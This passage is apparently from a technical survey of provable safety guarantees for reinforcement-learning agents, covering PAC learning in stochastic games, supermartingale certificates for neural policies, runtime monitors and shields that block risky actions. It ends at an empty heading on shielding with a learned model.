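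Until a hatch opens, the two models produce identical experience, so the robot can only guess. The chance that a hatch opens within $m$ pushes is $1-(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is one in a million, a hatch opens within 10,000 pushes only about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, any rule for guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of the two models.

Yang and colleagues showed that a PAC algorithm would need at least $\ln(2\delta)/\ln(1-p)$ samples here. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is 2.3 million pushes if $p$ is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if it is one in a billion. The designers don't know $p$, so no number fixed in advance is enough. Better exploration wouldn't help, since the bound holds even when the learner can sample any state and action.

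Unlimited time makes a guarantee difficult. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out that with a deadline or a discount factor, a small change in the transition probabilities changes the value only slightly. For example, suppose each push takes a robot to its goal with probability $p$. If the robot has 100 pushes, raising $p$ from zero to one in a million raises its best probability of reaching the goal from 0 to only about 0.0001. With unlimited time, the same change raises that probability from 0 to 1.

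### An opponent who hides its moves

An opponent creates a second problem, which a deadline doesn't solve. Asadi and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent moves first and has one action that takes the agent straight to the target. For example, a guard at the entrance to a building can wave a robot through to its goal or send it into the corridors. If the guard always waves it through during training, the robot records a perfect success rate but learns nothing about the corridors. After training, the guard can send the robot into the corridors.

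Positive results therefore assume that both players explore during learning. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes that the learner can choose the opponent's actions or that the opponent plays fairly during learning. A simulator that controls both sides meets this condition, as it does for minimax-Q. The guarantee then holds against hostile opponents, provided they have no actions that were missing from the simulator.

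If the opponent can act freely during learning, the designers can settle for a weaker guarantee. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) compares the agent's total reward while learning with what the max-min value would have given it. A guard who lets the robot through doesn't worsen this measure, because every run is a success. But the robot still has no policy it can rely on when the guard changes its behaviour.

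A more ambitious standard is to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. The same paper proves that this can be infeasible, because in the hardest games the agent's total shortfall after $K$ runs of $N$ steps is at least of the order of $\min\{\sqrt{2^N K},\,K\}$. With runs of 30 steps, the average shortfall per run may not shrink until the agent has played about a billion runs.

Learning is easier if the opponent reveals its policy after each run. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give efficient algorithms for this case, as long as either the opponent's policies or the policies used for comparison form a small set. They also prove that learning is hard without this disclosure, even if both sets are small. Learning is harder still against an opponent that adapts to the agent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*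 (2024) notes that seeing such an opponent's past policies gives the agent no advantage in general, because the agent needs to know how the opponent would have responded to a policy the agent never tried.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

The simplest remedy for rare transitions is to set a deadline, which is reasonable for most robot tasks. Yang and colleagues proved that a PAC algorithm exists for any one-player task whose outcome is settled within a known number of steps.

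For a task without a deadline, the designers may know a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability. The robot can then ignore a transition it hasn't seen after many attempts, with only a small chance of error. For example, if $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and a push can open a hatch, the chance that 700 pushes all fail is at most $0.99^{700}$, or about 0.0009.

Ashok and colleagues used this assumption in the first algorithm with PAC guarantees for reaching a target in a turn-based stochastic game. It counts transitions and assigns each outcome only the lowest probability that the data support. Suppose an action led to the goal in 900 of 1,000 tries and to a crash in the other 100. A standard inequality puts each true probability within about 0.051 of its observed frequency, with 99% confidence. The algorithm therefore assigns 0.849 to the goal and 0.049 to the crash, leaving about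 0.103 unassigned. Counting that remainder as failure gives a lower bound of 0.849 on the action's value, and counting it as success gives an upper bound of 0.951. Value iteration with two-sided bounds then propagates both bounds back to earlier states.

Ashok and colleagues' algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. An earlier one-player method needed simulations longer than the age of the universe before it updated a single value, even for a system with 12 states. However, the newer algorithm doesn't fix the number of samples in advance. The user can stop it at any time and get an interval that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, but that interval may still run from 0 to 1. For most designers, this is probably more useful than a guarantee that requires an enormous number of samples $m$.

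Designers who don't know $p_{\min}$ can try smaller and smaller guesses. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) do this for problems without an opponent in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. Their algorithm halves the guess, along with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, at each stage. If the true minimum is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. They proved that, with probability 1, every policy after some stage is optimal. But the user can't tell when that stage has arrived, because it depends on $p_{\min}$ and on the gap between the best policies and the rest.

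A known transition graph shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. With it, the robot can solve the hatch problem without pushing either hatch, because the two models have different graphs. Suppose instead that either hatch can lead to either place. When opened, the correct hatch leads to the goal nine times in ten, and the other hatch does so one time in ten. Both models then have the same graph, and the robot still needs around a million pushes. Without a deadline, a known graph must therefore be combined with another assumption, such as a limit on how long the system takes to settle.

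### Bounding the time to success

Asadi and colleagues instead assume a bound on the expected conditional distance, which measures how long successful runs take. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the agent reaches the target, and let $B(\sigma)$ be the set of agent policies with the highest reach probability against the opponent policy $\sigma$. The expected conditional distance is

$$\sup_{\sigma}\;\inf_{\pi\in B(\sigma)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\sigma}\big[\,T \;\big|\; T<\infty\,\big].$$

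For each opponent policy, this measure takes the time of the fastest among the agent's most successful replies, counting only runs that reach the goal. It then takes the longest of these times over all opponent policies.

If this distance is at most $L$, a deadline of $2(L+1)/\varepsilon$ steps lowers the max-min value by at most $\varepsilon/2$. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of successful runs can take more than $2/\varepsilon$ times the average number of steps. The learner can then solve the game with the deadline and allow up to $\varepsilon/2$ for its own errors.

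The definition has to cover every opponent policy, as one of their examples shows. A robot can take a shortcut that succeeds with probability 0.9, or go to a gate where a guard can either send it along a route that succeeds with probability 0.8 or make it wait. A waiting robot gets through to the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. With unlimited time, making the robot wait is a mistake, because it eventually gets through. With a deadline of 100 steps, making it wait is the guard's best move, because the robot's chance of reaching the goal from the gate is then only about 9%.

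The definition above gives a distance of 1,001 here, because the robot's best reply to a guard who always makes it wait is to go to the gate and wait about 1,000 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the deadline becomes 20,040 steps. Five simpler definitions give a distance of 1 or 2, which would make the deadline far too short.

The distance is always finite, but designers may not know a useful bound on it. The general bound is $(1/p_{\min})^{|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For ten states and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the bound is ten billion steps.

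### Learning with private information

Earlier PAC methods for turn-based games used one program that saw everything. LeTuReGa, an algorithm that Asadi and colleagues published in 2026, gives each player a separate program. A player sees the state only on its own turn, never sees the other player's actions, and can't communicate with the other player. Both players know whose turn it is and whether the agent has reached the target.

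A player in this position can't estimate the transition probabilities, because it often doesn't see where its action led, so it learns which actions win instead. The program treats the same place at different steps as different states and works backwards from the deadline. To learn what to do at step 7, for example, it uses policies from earlier rounds of training for the first six steps, tries an action at step 7, and then follows the actions it has already chosen for the later steps. A bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options by trying them repeatedly, decides which action to try next and which to keep.

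This works only for states that the player reaches. Each program therefore starts by marking all of its own states as unexplored, and it counts reaching an unexplored state as a win. This gives the guard at the entrance a reason to send the robot into the corridors. A state loses its mark after enough visits. Training ends when a round removes no marks for either player.

With a deadline of $N$ steps and $|A|$ actions, the number of moves needed is at most of the order of

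$$\frac{|S|^3 N^7 |A|}{\varepsilon^3}\,\log\frac{|S|^2N^2}{\delta}.$$

For ten states, ten steps, two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 20 trillion moves, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. If the designers have a bound of 10 on the expected conditional distance instead of a deadline, the figure rises to $2\times10^{20}$. The result therefore proves that such learning is possible, but it is far from a practical method. The guarantee also requires both players to run their assigned programs, so a guard who ignored its program could still hide the corridors.

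### When both players move at once

He and Parker study games with simultaneous moves, in which one learner controls both players during training and knows the transition graph. For every state and joint action (one action for each player), it records how often each next state follows. After $k$ visits, the true distribution is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\ln\frac{2^{|S|}-2}{\delta'}}$$

of the observed shares with probability at least $1-\delta'$, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. The distributions within this distance form a confidence set. Four times as many visits halve its radius, apart from small adjustments to $\delta'$.

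Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up over a run. If every estimated distribution is within $d$ of the true one, the predicted distribution of states after $h$ steps is within $hd$ of the true one. Over $N$ steps, the error in the value is therefore at most $\tfrac12 R N^2 d$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step. With ten steps, $R = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, this bound is 0.5. The learner stops when the bound falls to $\varepsilon/4$.

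Until then, it picks the pair of policies with the highest chance of reaching a joint action that needs more visits, assuming the least favourable model in the confidence set. In a game called Delayed Coordination, this took 43 million sampled runs, compared with 730 million for random play. On another benchmark, random play needed only about 2% more runs.

The learner seeks a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone, and accepts a pair if neither could gain more than $\varepsilon$ this way. The players' interests need not be opposed. Two drivers, for example, can be in equilibrium because each relies on the other's wish to avoid a crash, but either driver's policy may then fail badly against someone who wants to crash. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are max-min policies, and He and Parker show that the learner then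 needs only about a quarter as many visits to each joint action.

The theorem for games without a deadline assumes that the players, acting together, can reach the target with probability 1 from every state. Taken literally, this excludes games in which a crash is permanent, so the version with a deadline is the safer choice for reach-avoid problems.

### What the bound comes to

With a deadline, the number of runs that He and Parker's algorithm needs is at most of the order of

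$$\frac{R^2 N^4 |S|^2 |A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

before constants and logarithms. Here $|A|$ counts joint actions, and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is a lower bound on the chance of reaching any relevant state and joint action when both players cooperate.

For a reward bound of 1, a horizon of 10, 100 states, 4 joint actions, a reach probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 1.6 trillion runs. A simulator that completes a million runs per second would need about 18 days. Including the constants and logarithms from the proof, with $\delta = 0.05$, raises the number to about 1.9 quadrillion runs, or 60 years at the same speed.

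The main benchmarks in He and Parker have only about four or five states. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, their learner used between 5.9 million and 43 million runs on the four games they used to compare ways of exploring. In a traffic-merging game, halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 raised the number of runs from 6.9 million to 31 million.

They also varied one quantity at a time in the game that had needed 5.9 million runs. The number of runs grew roughly as the 1.44th power of the number of states, the 3.94th power of the horizon and the 2.11th power of $1/\varepsilon$. If all three trends held at once, the 100-state problem above would need about 1.3 trillion runs. The simple formula gives a similar figure, but partly by luck, because it omits constants and the two games may differ in $p_{\text{reach}}$.

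Most of these runs can be necessary, even though the learner found exactly optimal policies in every benchmark that has one. In a typical run of Delayed Coordination, where the players must cooperate three times in a row, the learned policies were worth 0 out of a possible 2 for the first third of training, then 1 until shortly before the learner stopped, when they became optimal. One joint action that was hard to reach had held up the learning.

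## How can a lower bound on a trained policy's success be proved?

Learning from sampled runs took millions of runs for games with about five states, so it can't give useful guarantees for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Designers who know the robot's equations of motion and the noise distribution can instead look for a certificate, which is a function of the state. Checking that this function has certain properties proves a lower bound on the probability of success.

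The usual certificates for neural-network policies rely on supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is at most its current value, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. If the gambler starts with £1 and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game.

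### The four conditions

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, applied this idea to a fixed policy in a system with noise and no opponent. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function $V$ that plays the part of the gambler's money. It proves that the policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ if it meets four conditions:

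- $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
- $V(x) \le 1$ in every possible starting state.
- $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
- For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$ in every state outside the target where $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$.

For $p = 0.95$, the level $1/(1-p)$ is 20.

Suppose a vehicle moves along an aisle with positions 0 to 5. The dock is at 0, a shelf it must not hit is at 5, and it starts at 2. At each step, it moves one position towards the dock with probability 0.8 and slips one position back with probability 0.2. A function that triples with each position meets all four conditions:

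| Position | 0 (dock) | 1 | 2 (start) | 3 | 4 | 5 (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Average next value | – | 0.29 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 7.8 | – |

To see why this proves a bound of 0.95, stop each run when the vehicle reaches the dock or $V$ reaches 20, whichever comes first. Let $q$ be the probability that $V$ reaches 20 first, and let $T$ be the number of steps before the run stops. Each of those steps lowers the expected value of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and $V$ is never negative, so

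$$20\,q + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; V(x_0) \;\le\; 1.$$

Neither term on the left can be negative, so $q$ is at most 0.05 and a run stops within $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. The vehicle therefore can't wander in the aisle forever, and it reaches the dock first with probability at least 0.95. In those runs it can't have crashed on the way, because $V$ is at least 20 in every unsafe state.

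The fixed fall $\varepsilon$ guarantees arrival. If the conditions allowed $\varepsilon = 0$, a robot parked safely at its starting point could have a certificate.

Since $V$ is 27 at the shelf, the same argument proves a success probability of at least $1 - 1/27$, or 0.963. The true probability is 0.985.

### Training a certificate and checking it

Nobody can write down a suitable $V$ for a real robot by inspection, so Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and $V$ as neural networks and train them in a loop between a learner and a verifier.

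The learner starts with a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. It then trains both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at sampled states. The result is only a candidate, because the conditions may fail between those states.

The verifier has to cover every state, so it lays a grid over the state space and requires a larger fall at each grid point than the certificate needs. The extra margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be these constants for the certificate, the equations of motion and the policy. If every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, the verifier checks that

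$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] < V(x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the two sides of the original condition by at most $\tau K$ in total, so $V$ also falls at that state. For example, with $L_V = 10$, $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $\tau = 0.001$, $V$ must fall by more than 0.04 at every grid point. To bound the expected value of $V$, the verifier divides the noise into intervals and uses an upper bound on $V$ for each one.

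If a check fails, the verifier returns the offending states as counterexamples. The learner adds them to its training data and adjusts the networks, and the verifier checks again with a finer grid. The loop ends when it produces a proof or reaches a time limit, in which case it returns "unknown".

In the original tests, the networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and the time limit was three hours. The first column of figures below is for policies with 100 rounds of initial training, and the second is for policies with only 20, which the loop then had to repair.

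| Task | Highest probability proved | Highest proved after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | None |
| Steering past two obstacles | 90.4% | 80.9% |

When the learner could change only the certificate, it found no proof for any of the three less-trained policies. On the linear system, the repaired policy had a higher bound than the policy that started with more training. The bounds therefore depend on how well the search went as well as on how good the policies were.

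### Tighter bounds

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) later proved stronger bounds from the same certificates by using the fact that $V$ needs time to climb to the dangerous level. In the aisle, $V$ falls by 13.3% on average at each step, so dividing it by $0.867^t$ after $t$ steps still gives a supermartingale. A crash takes at least three slips, and by then the quotient must have reached $27/0.867^3$, or about 41. The vehicle therefore crashes with probability at most 0.024, which raises the proved bound from 0.963 to 0.976 with no change to $V$.

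In the paper's test, which simulated a robot moving through nine rooms, this argument raised one lower bound from 0.9 to 0.918 and another from 0.99 to 0.99866. The gain matters because the paper's method runs several policies in sequence, each starting where the previous one ends. With five policies, raising each bound from 0.9 to 0.918 raises the guaranteed probability of success for the whole trip from 0.59 to 0.65.

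Bounds close to 1 used to be impractical to prove because they need very steep certificates. To prove 99.9999%, $V$ has to rise from 1 in the starting set to a million in the unsafe set. If the two sets are one unit apart, $L_V$ is at least 999,999, and the verifier needs an extremely fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, trained the network to represent the logarithm of $V$ instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. This makes the condition on the average fall harder to satisfy, but they found that the benefit of the gentler slope was greater. They also computed tighter Lipschitz constants and refined the grid only where a finer one could help. With these changes, they proved bounds as high as 99.9999%.

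The method still suits only systems with few dimensions, because the verifier's grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as grids in dynamic programming do.

### Adding an opponent

All the proofs so far concern noise alone. For a worst-case bound, the fourth condition has to hold for every action $d$ that the opponent may take:

$$\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(x') \mid x, \pi(x), d\big] \;\le\; V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

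The proof then works as before and gives a lower bound on the worst-case probability that the policy $\pi$ succeeds. The bound holds even if the opponent has studied the agent, randomizes or changes tactics during a run, because $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average after each action the opponent is permitted to take, and therefore after any random mix of these actions. If the policy is deterministic, the bound also holds when the opponent sees the agent's action first, since the condition already uses $\pi(x)$.

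Kiefer and colleagues prove the avoidance half of this argument for games. They take a function between 0 and 1 that is 0 at the failure state. If, after any history of play, the function's average next value is at least its current value, then the probability of avoiding failure is at least its starting value.

Suppose a forklift driver in the aisle example can set the slip probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.24 at each step. At 0.24, the average next value of $V$ is still 97.3% of the current one, so the original certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.963 against every such driver. If the driver can raise the slip probability to 0.3, $V$ can rise by 13% on average and the certificate fails. A function that doubles with each position, instead of tripling, still falls by 5% on average at that slip probability. Its value at the shelf is 8, so it proves a worst-case success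 probability of at least 0.875, compared with the true value of 0.935.

The opponent makes checking harder, because the verifier must cover every combination of state and opponent action. If the opponent's push has two components and the verifier divides each into 20 intervals, every grid point needs 400 checks instead of one. In the aisle example, the average is linear in the slip probability, so checking the two extreme values is enough. But with a neural-network certificate, the most damaging push may lie anywhere in the permitted range. The learner's task is also harder, because it must find one function that decreases whatever the opponent does.

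*Linear Temporal Logic Satisfaction in Adversarial Environments using Secure Control Barrier Certificates* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2019) defines a certificate of this kind for avoiding an unsafe set until a deadline. The adversary sees the agent's action before replying. Even under the worst reply, the certificate's expected increase per step must be at most $c$. If the certificate is at most $\delta$ at the start and above 1 in the unsafe set, the probability of failure within $N$ steps is at most $\delta + cN$. With $\delta = 0.02$, $c = 0.001$ and 30 steps, the bound is 0.05. The method finds polynomial certificates for systems with polynomial equations of motion. It doesn't require the agent to reach a goal, and it doesn't involve a learned policy. In the worked example, the computed certificate falls below 1 in part of an obstacle, as noted in the paper. This violates the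 condition on the unsafe set and shows why the separate verifier matters.

In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) present certificates for turn-based games with finitely many states. A certificate proves that the agent stays in a safe region with at least a given probability against every opponent strategy. If the agent is certain to complete its task whenever it stays in the region, it completes the task with at least that probability. One certificate usually permits many policies, so the agent can change its plan during a run and keep the guarantee.

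Baier and colleagues report that none of the earlier certificate work they reviewed dealt with stochastic games. Their review doesn't cover the 2019 method, which doesn't use neural policies. No published tool appears to have proved a reach-avoid bound for a neural-network policy in a continuous game with both noise and an opponent. The theory for such a tool is simple, and the obstacle is the computation needed to find and check the certificate.

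### Advances in 2026

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, let the certificate depend on the number of steps left, which suits tasks with a deadline. Their function $R(x,i)$ approximates the probability of success from state $x$ with $i$ steps left, so a high value is good. In the simplest version, it may exceed the correct values (1 in the target, 0 in the unsafe set, and 0 elsewhere when time runs out) by at most a tolerance $\alpha$. In all other cases it must satisfy

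$$R(x,i) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(x',i-1)] + \beta_i.$$

This is the dynamic programming recursion for a fixed policy, with an allowance $\beta_i$ for error at each step. The probability of success within $H$ steps is then at least $R(x_0,H) - \alpha - \sum_i \beta_i$. If $R$ is 0.97 at the start, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and each of ten steps has an allowance of 0.002, the bound is 0.94.

Mazouz and colleagues show that the 2023 certificate is a special case of their framework. They use polynomials instead of neural networks, so a standard type of convex optimisation can find the certificate without a grid. The method can design a polynomial controller at the same time, but its model has no opponent.

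A second advance deals with models that have unknown constants, such as the slipperiness of a floor. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds these constants to the state as coordinates that never change, so one certificate can cover a range of values. The policy may also depend on the constants, so designers who can't measure them need a certificate for a policy that doesn't use them.

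Mallik and Žikelić distinguish "angelic" bounds, which some policy achieves, from "demonic" bounds, which hold for every policy. Demonic bounds are useful for games because they bound the worst-case probability when the designers fix the agent's policy and leave only the opponent's actions open. But the tests used random walks with polynomial equations and no neural policies.

The third advance connects certificates with the value functions that reinforcement learning already computes. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that, with a suitable reward, subtracting a policy's discounted value from a constant gives a certificate. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal and stays there. Its expected future reward rises on average as it gets closer, so the constant minus that reward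 falls.

The result applies only to policies that succeed with probability 1, so it can't certify a robot that succeeds 95% of the time. The required fall can also be very small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an average of up to 100 steps to the goal, the theorem guarantees a fall of only 0.0037 per step in a function that can be as large as 100, and a small error in a neural network could hide that fall. The experiments avoided this problem by solving for the values exactly on finite grid worlds. Pan and colleagues' learned lower bounds cover probabilities below 1, but nothing checks the network's output over the whole region.

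### When the search fails

Failure to find a certificate doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. With a slip probability of 0.3, the tripling function fails in the aisle, although the vehicle reaches the dock with probability 0.935. The learner may have stopped at a poor candidate, the grid may have been too coarse, or the network may have been too simple to represent a valid certificate.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, some safe region gives a lower bound as close as desired to the true probability of success, and in a finite system some region gives that probability exactly. Their example is a random walk that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and succeeds if it ever reaches 0. Starting from 10, it succeeds with probability 0.670. A certificate for the region below 50 proves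 a lower bound of 0.62, and the same formula for the region below 100 gives 0.66. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network or polynomial can represent the certificate, or that a program will find it.

### Checking a certificate during operation

A proof covers only the modelled dynamics, noise and opponent actions. If the designers of the aisle vehicle measured a slip probability of 0.2 but the real floor has one of 0.3, the vehicle succeeds with a probability of only 0.935, even though their proof of 0.963 contains no mistake. The same problem arises if a forklift driver can do something the model leaves out.

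*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses such errors with a monitor that tests the certificate while the robot is running. In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target, and each step takes it 0.01 forwards or, with probability 0.25, 0.01 backwards. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. An unmodelled slope between positions 3 and 7 makes backward steps more likely.

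A single slip doesn't show that the model is wrong, so the monitor accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of its wealth on a slip at each step. If it stakes half, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. With the modelled slip probability of 0.25, the expected wealth stays constant, so the wealth is also a supermartingale and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the robot runs. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. If the real slip probability is 0.5, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

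Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor runs several betting strategies at once, some of which give more weight to recent observations or to those from nearby states. In their tests, this improved detection of violations confined to one part of the state space.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, but the robot may still succeed. On a gentle slope, for example, the hill robot makes progress more slowly than the certificate requires but still reaches its target. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because the theory limits false alarms but not missed or late ones. The monitor also provides no evidence about places the robot hasn't visited. If the certificate's condition covers every permitted opponent action, the betting argument should extend to games, because no permitted opponent could raise the monitor's wealth on average. But an opponent with an unmodelled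 move could behave as expected until the step on which it causes a crash, leaving the monitor no time to raise an alarm.

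## How can unsafe actions be blocked while the agent learns and acts?

A shield checks each action before the robot takes it, during training and afterwards, and blocks or replaces any whose risk is too high. A monitor, by contrast, may not raise an alarm until the robot has done something dangerous. A shield needs a model of everything that affects safety, but it doesn't need information about the rewards.

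Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define an action's risk as the probability of eventually entering the unsafe set if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. If the model includes an opponent, the opponent does its worst. Let $W(x')$ be the max-min probability of avoiding the unsafe set from state $x'$, which the earlier recursion can compute. Then

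$$\text{risk}(x,a) = 1 - \min_{d}\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a,d)\,W(x').$$

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias what the agent learns, because the action the agent chose is not the one that produced the result.

### One state, three actions

Suppose a warehouse vehicle at a junction can back into a side bay, take the long way to the dock, or take a shortcut past a forklift. The forklift driver sees the vehicle's choice and either holds back or pulls out. The first two columns of figures give the collision risk for each response.

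| Action | Driver holds back | Driver pulls out | Worst-case risk | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of twice the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back into the bay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Long way | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Shortcut | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Blocked | Blocked |

If the designers assumed that the driver pulls out at random one time in five, the shortcut's risk would be at most 0.028, and the absolute limit would allow the shortcut.

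The two kinds of limit differ most in very dangerous and very safe states. If a wet floor raised the three risks to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, no action would meet the absolute limit, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield would fall back to the least risky action. The relative limit, twice the lowest risk, would still allow the first two. But if the safest action has no risk, the relative limit is zero and blocks every risky action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compared shields on four models. Each had a policy with zero risk, so a limit set as any multiple of the lowest risk allowed no risky choice.

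### A small risk at every step

Limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot can always stop safely, but each step forward carries a 1% risk of collision. A shield with a 1% limit allows every step, because it calculates each step's risk as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterward. If the robot instead keeps moving forward, the probability of at least one collision over 100 steps is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

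In a smaller example from Heck and colleagues, an agent encounters two avoidable hazards and one unavoidable hazard, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. If the limit is 0.2 for the whole run, the agent can go through one avoidable hazard, for a total risk of 0.19, but not both, which would raise the total to 0.271. A shield based only on the current state doesn't record whether the agent has already gone through the first avoidable hazard when it reaches the second. With a limit of 0.2 on each action, this shield allows both.

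The excess can be large in practice. In Heck and colleagues' power-management task, one agent had a failure probability of 0.479, against a limit of 0.01. A shield that allowed a fixed margin above the lowest risk blocked nothing, so the probability stayed at 0.479. A shield that also considered the run's history reduced it to 0.010 and still allowed 79% of the agent's actions. All these models include noise but no opponent.

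Even a shield with memory can't enforce a limit on the probability of failure for every agent without sometimes interfering with one that would have met the limit anyway. Heck and colleagues prove this with a fork where chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to fail. If the limit is 0.5, an agent may fail on one side but not both. The shield observes only the side taken in the current run, so when an agent chooses the failing action, the shield can't tell whether it would have done the same on the other side.

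### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by making the agent commit in advance. The state includes a risk budget $q$, which starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses a budget $q(x')$ for every possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,q(x') \le q.$$

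Each state's new budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state needs a budget of 1. At the fork, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, but it must do so before it knows which way it will go.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the probability of failure is 1 in an unsafe state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 elsewhere. If the budget bounds the probability of failure over $n$ steps from every next state, then the average of those budgets, which is at most $q$, bounds the probability of failure over $n+1$ steps from the current state.

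Suppose the robot whose steps each carry a 1% risk of collision has a budget of 0.05. The first step uses 0.01 of the budget, and the remaining 0.04 is spread over the 99% of cases without a collision, which gives about 0.0404 in each. After five safe steps, the budget is down to 0.001. The robot can then take a sixth step with a probability of only about 0.1, and otherwise has to stop.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the method on six simulated tasks, with limits from 0.001 to 0.05. In one, the agent had to cross a bridge over lava on a 20 × 20 grid with at most a 1% chance of falling in, although 4% of its moves went in a random direction. Another was a version of Pacman with one ghost and over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all six tasks, and earned all or nearly all of the reward on the four grid tasks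 with a goal. Two standard methods that constrain the average cost also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned a good reward on every task, partly because the limits were so strict. With a limit of 0.5, one of them found the best policy on the two simpler tasks tested, though more slowly.

The shield requires the transition probabilities that affect safety, and it models the ghost's moves as random. A ghost that changed its behaviour to catch the agent could raise the risk above the limit.

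### Shields against an opponent

Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, TempestPy, can treat other agents as opponents. It computes the worst-case risk of every action in a turn-based game, using the two-sided bounds described earlier, and passes the permitted actions to a standard learning program.

In their test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without being caught by a second agent. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent with a risk limit of zero quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent earned little reward, and its number of captures kept rising.

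With a limit of zero, risk doesn't accumulate over steps, so the test doesn't show how well a positive limit works against an opponent. The second agent also followed a fixed patrol route, although the shield allowed for an adversary. A separate test used positive limits of 0.01 and 0.001 but had no opponent. In that test, the shields kept falls into lava rare on slippery ground.

The opponent in a worst-case calculation can be the agent's own regular controller. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) train an emergency controller to keep the system safe even if the regular controller chooses the worst possible actions. Any other vehicle would be modeled as part of the noise rather than as an opponent.

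### Shielding with a learned model

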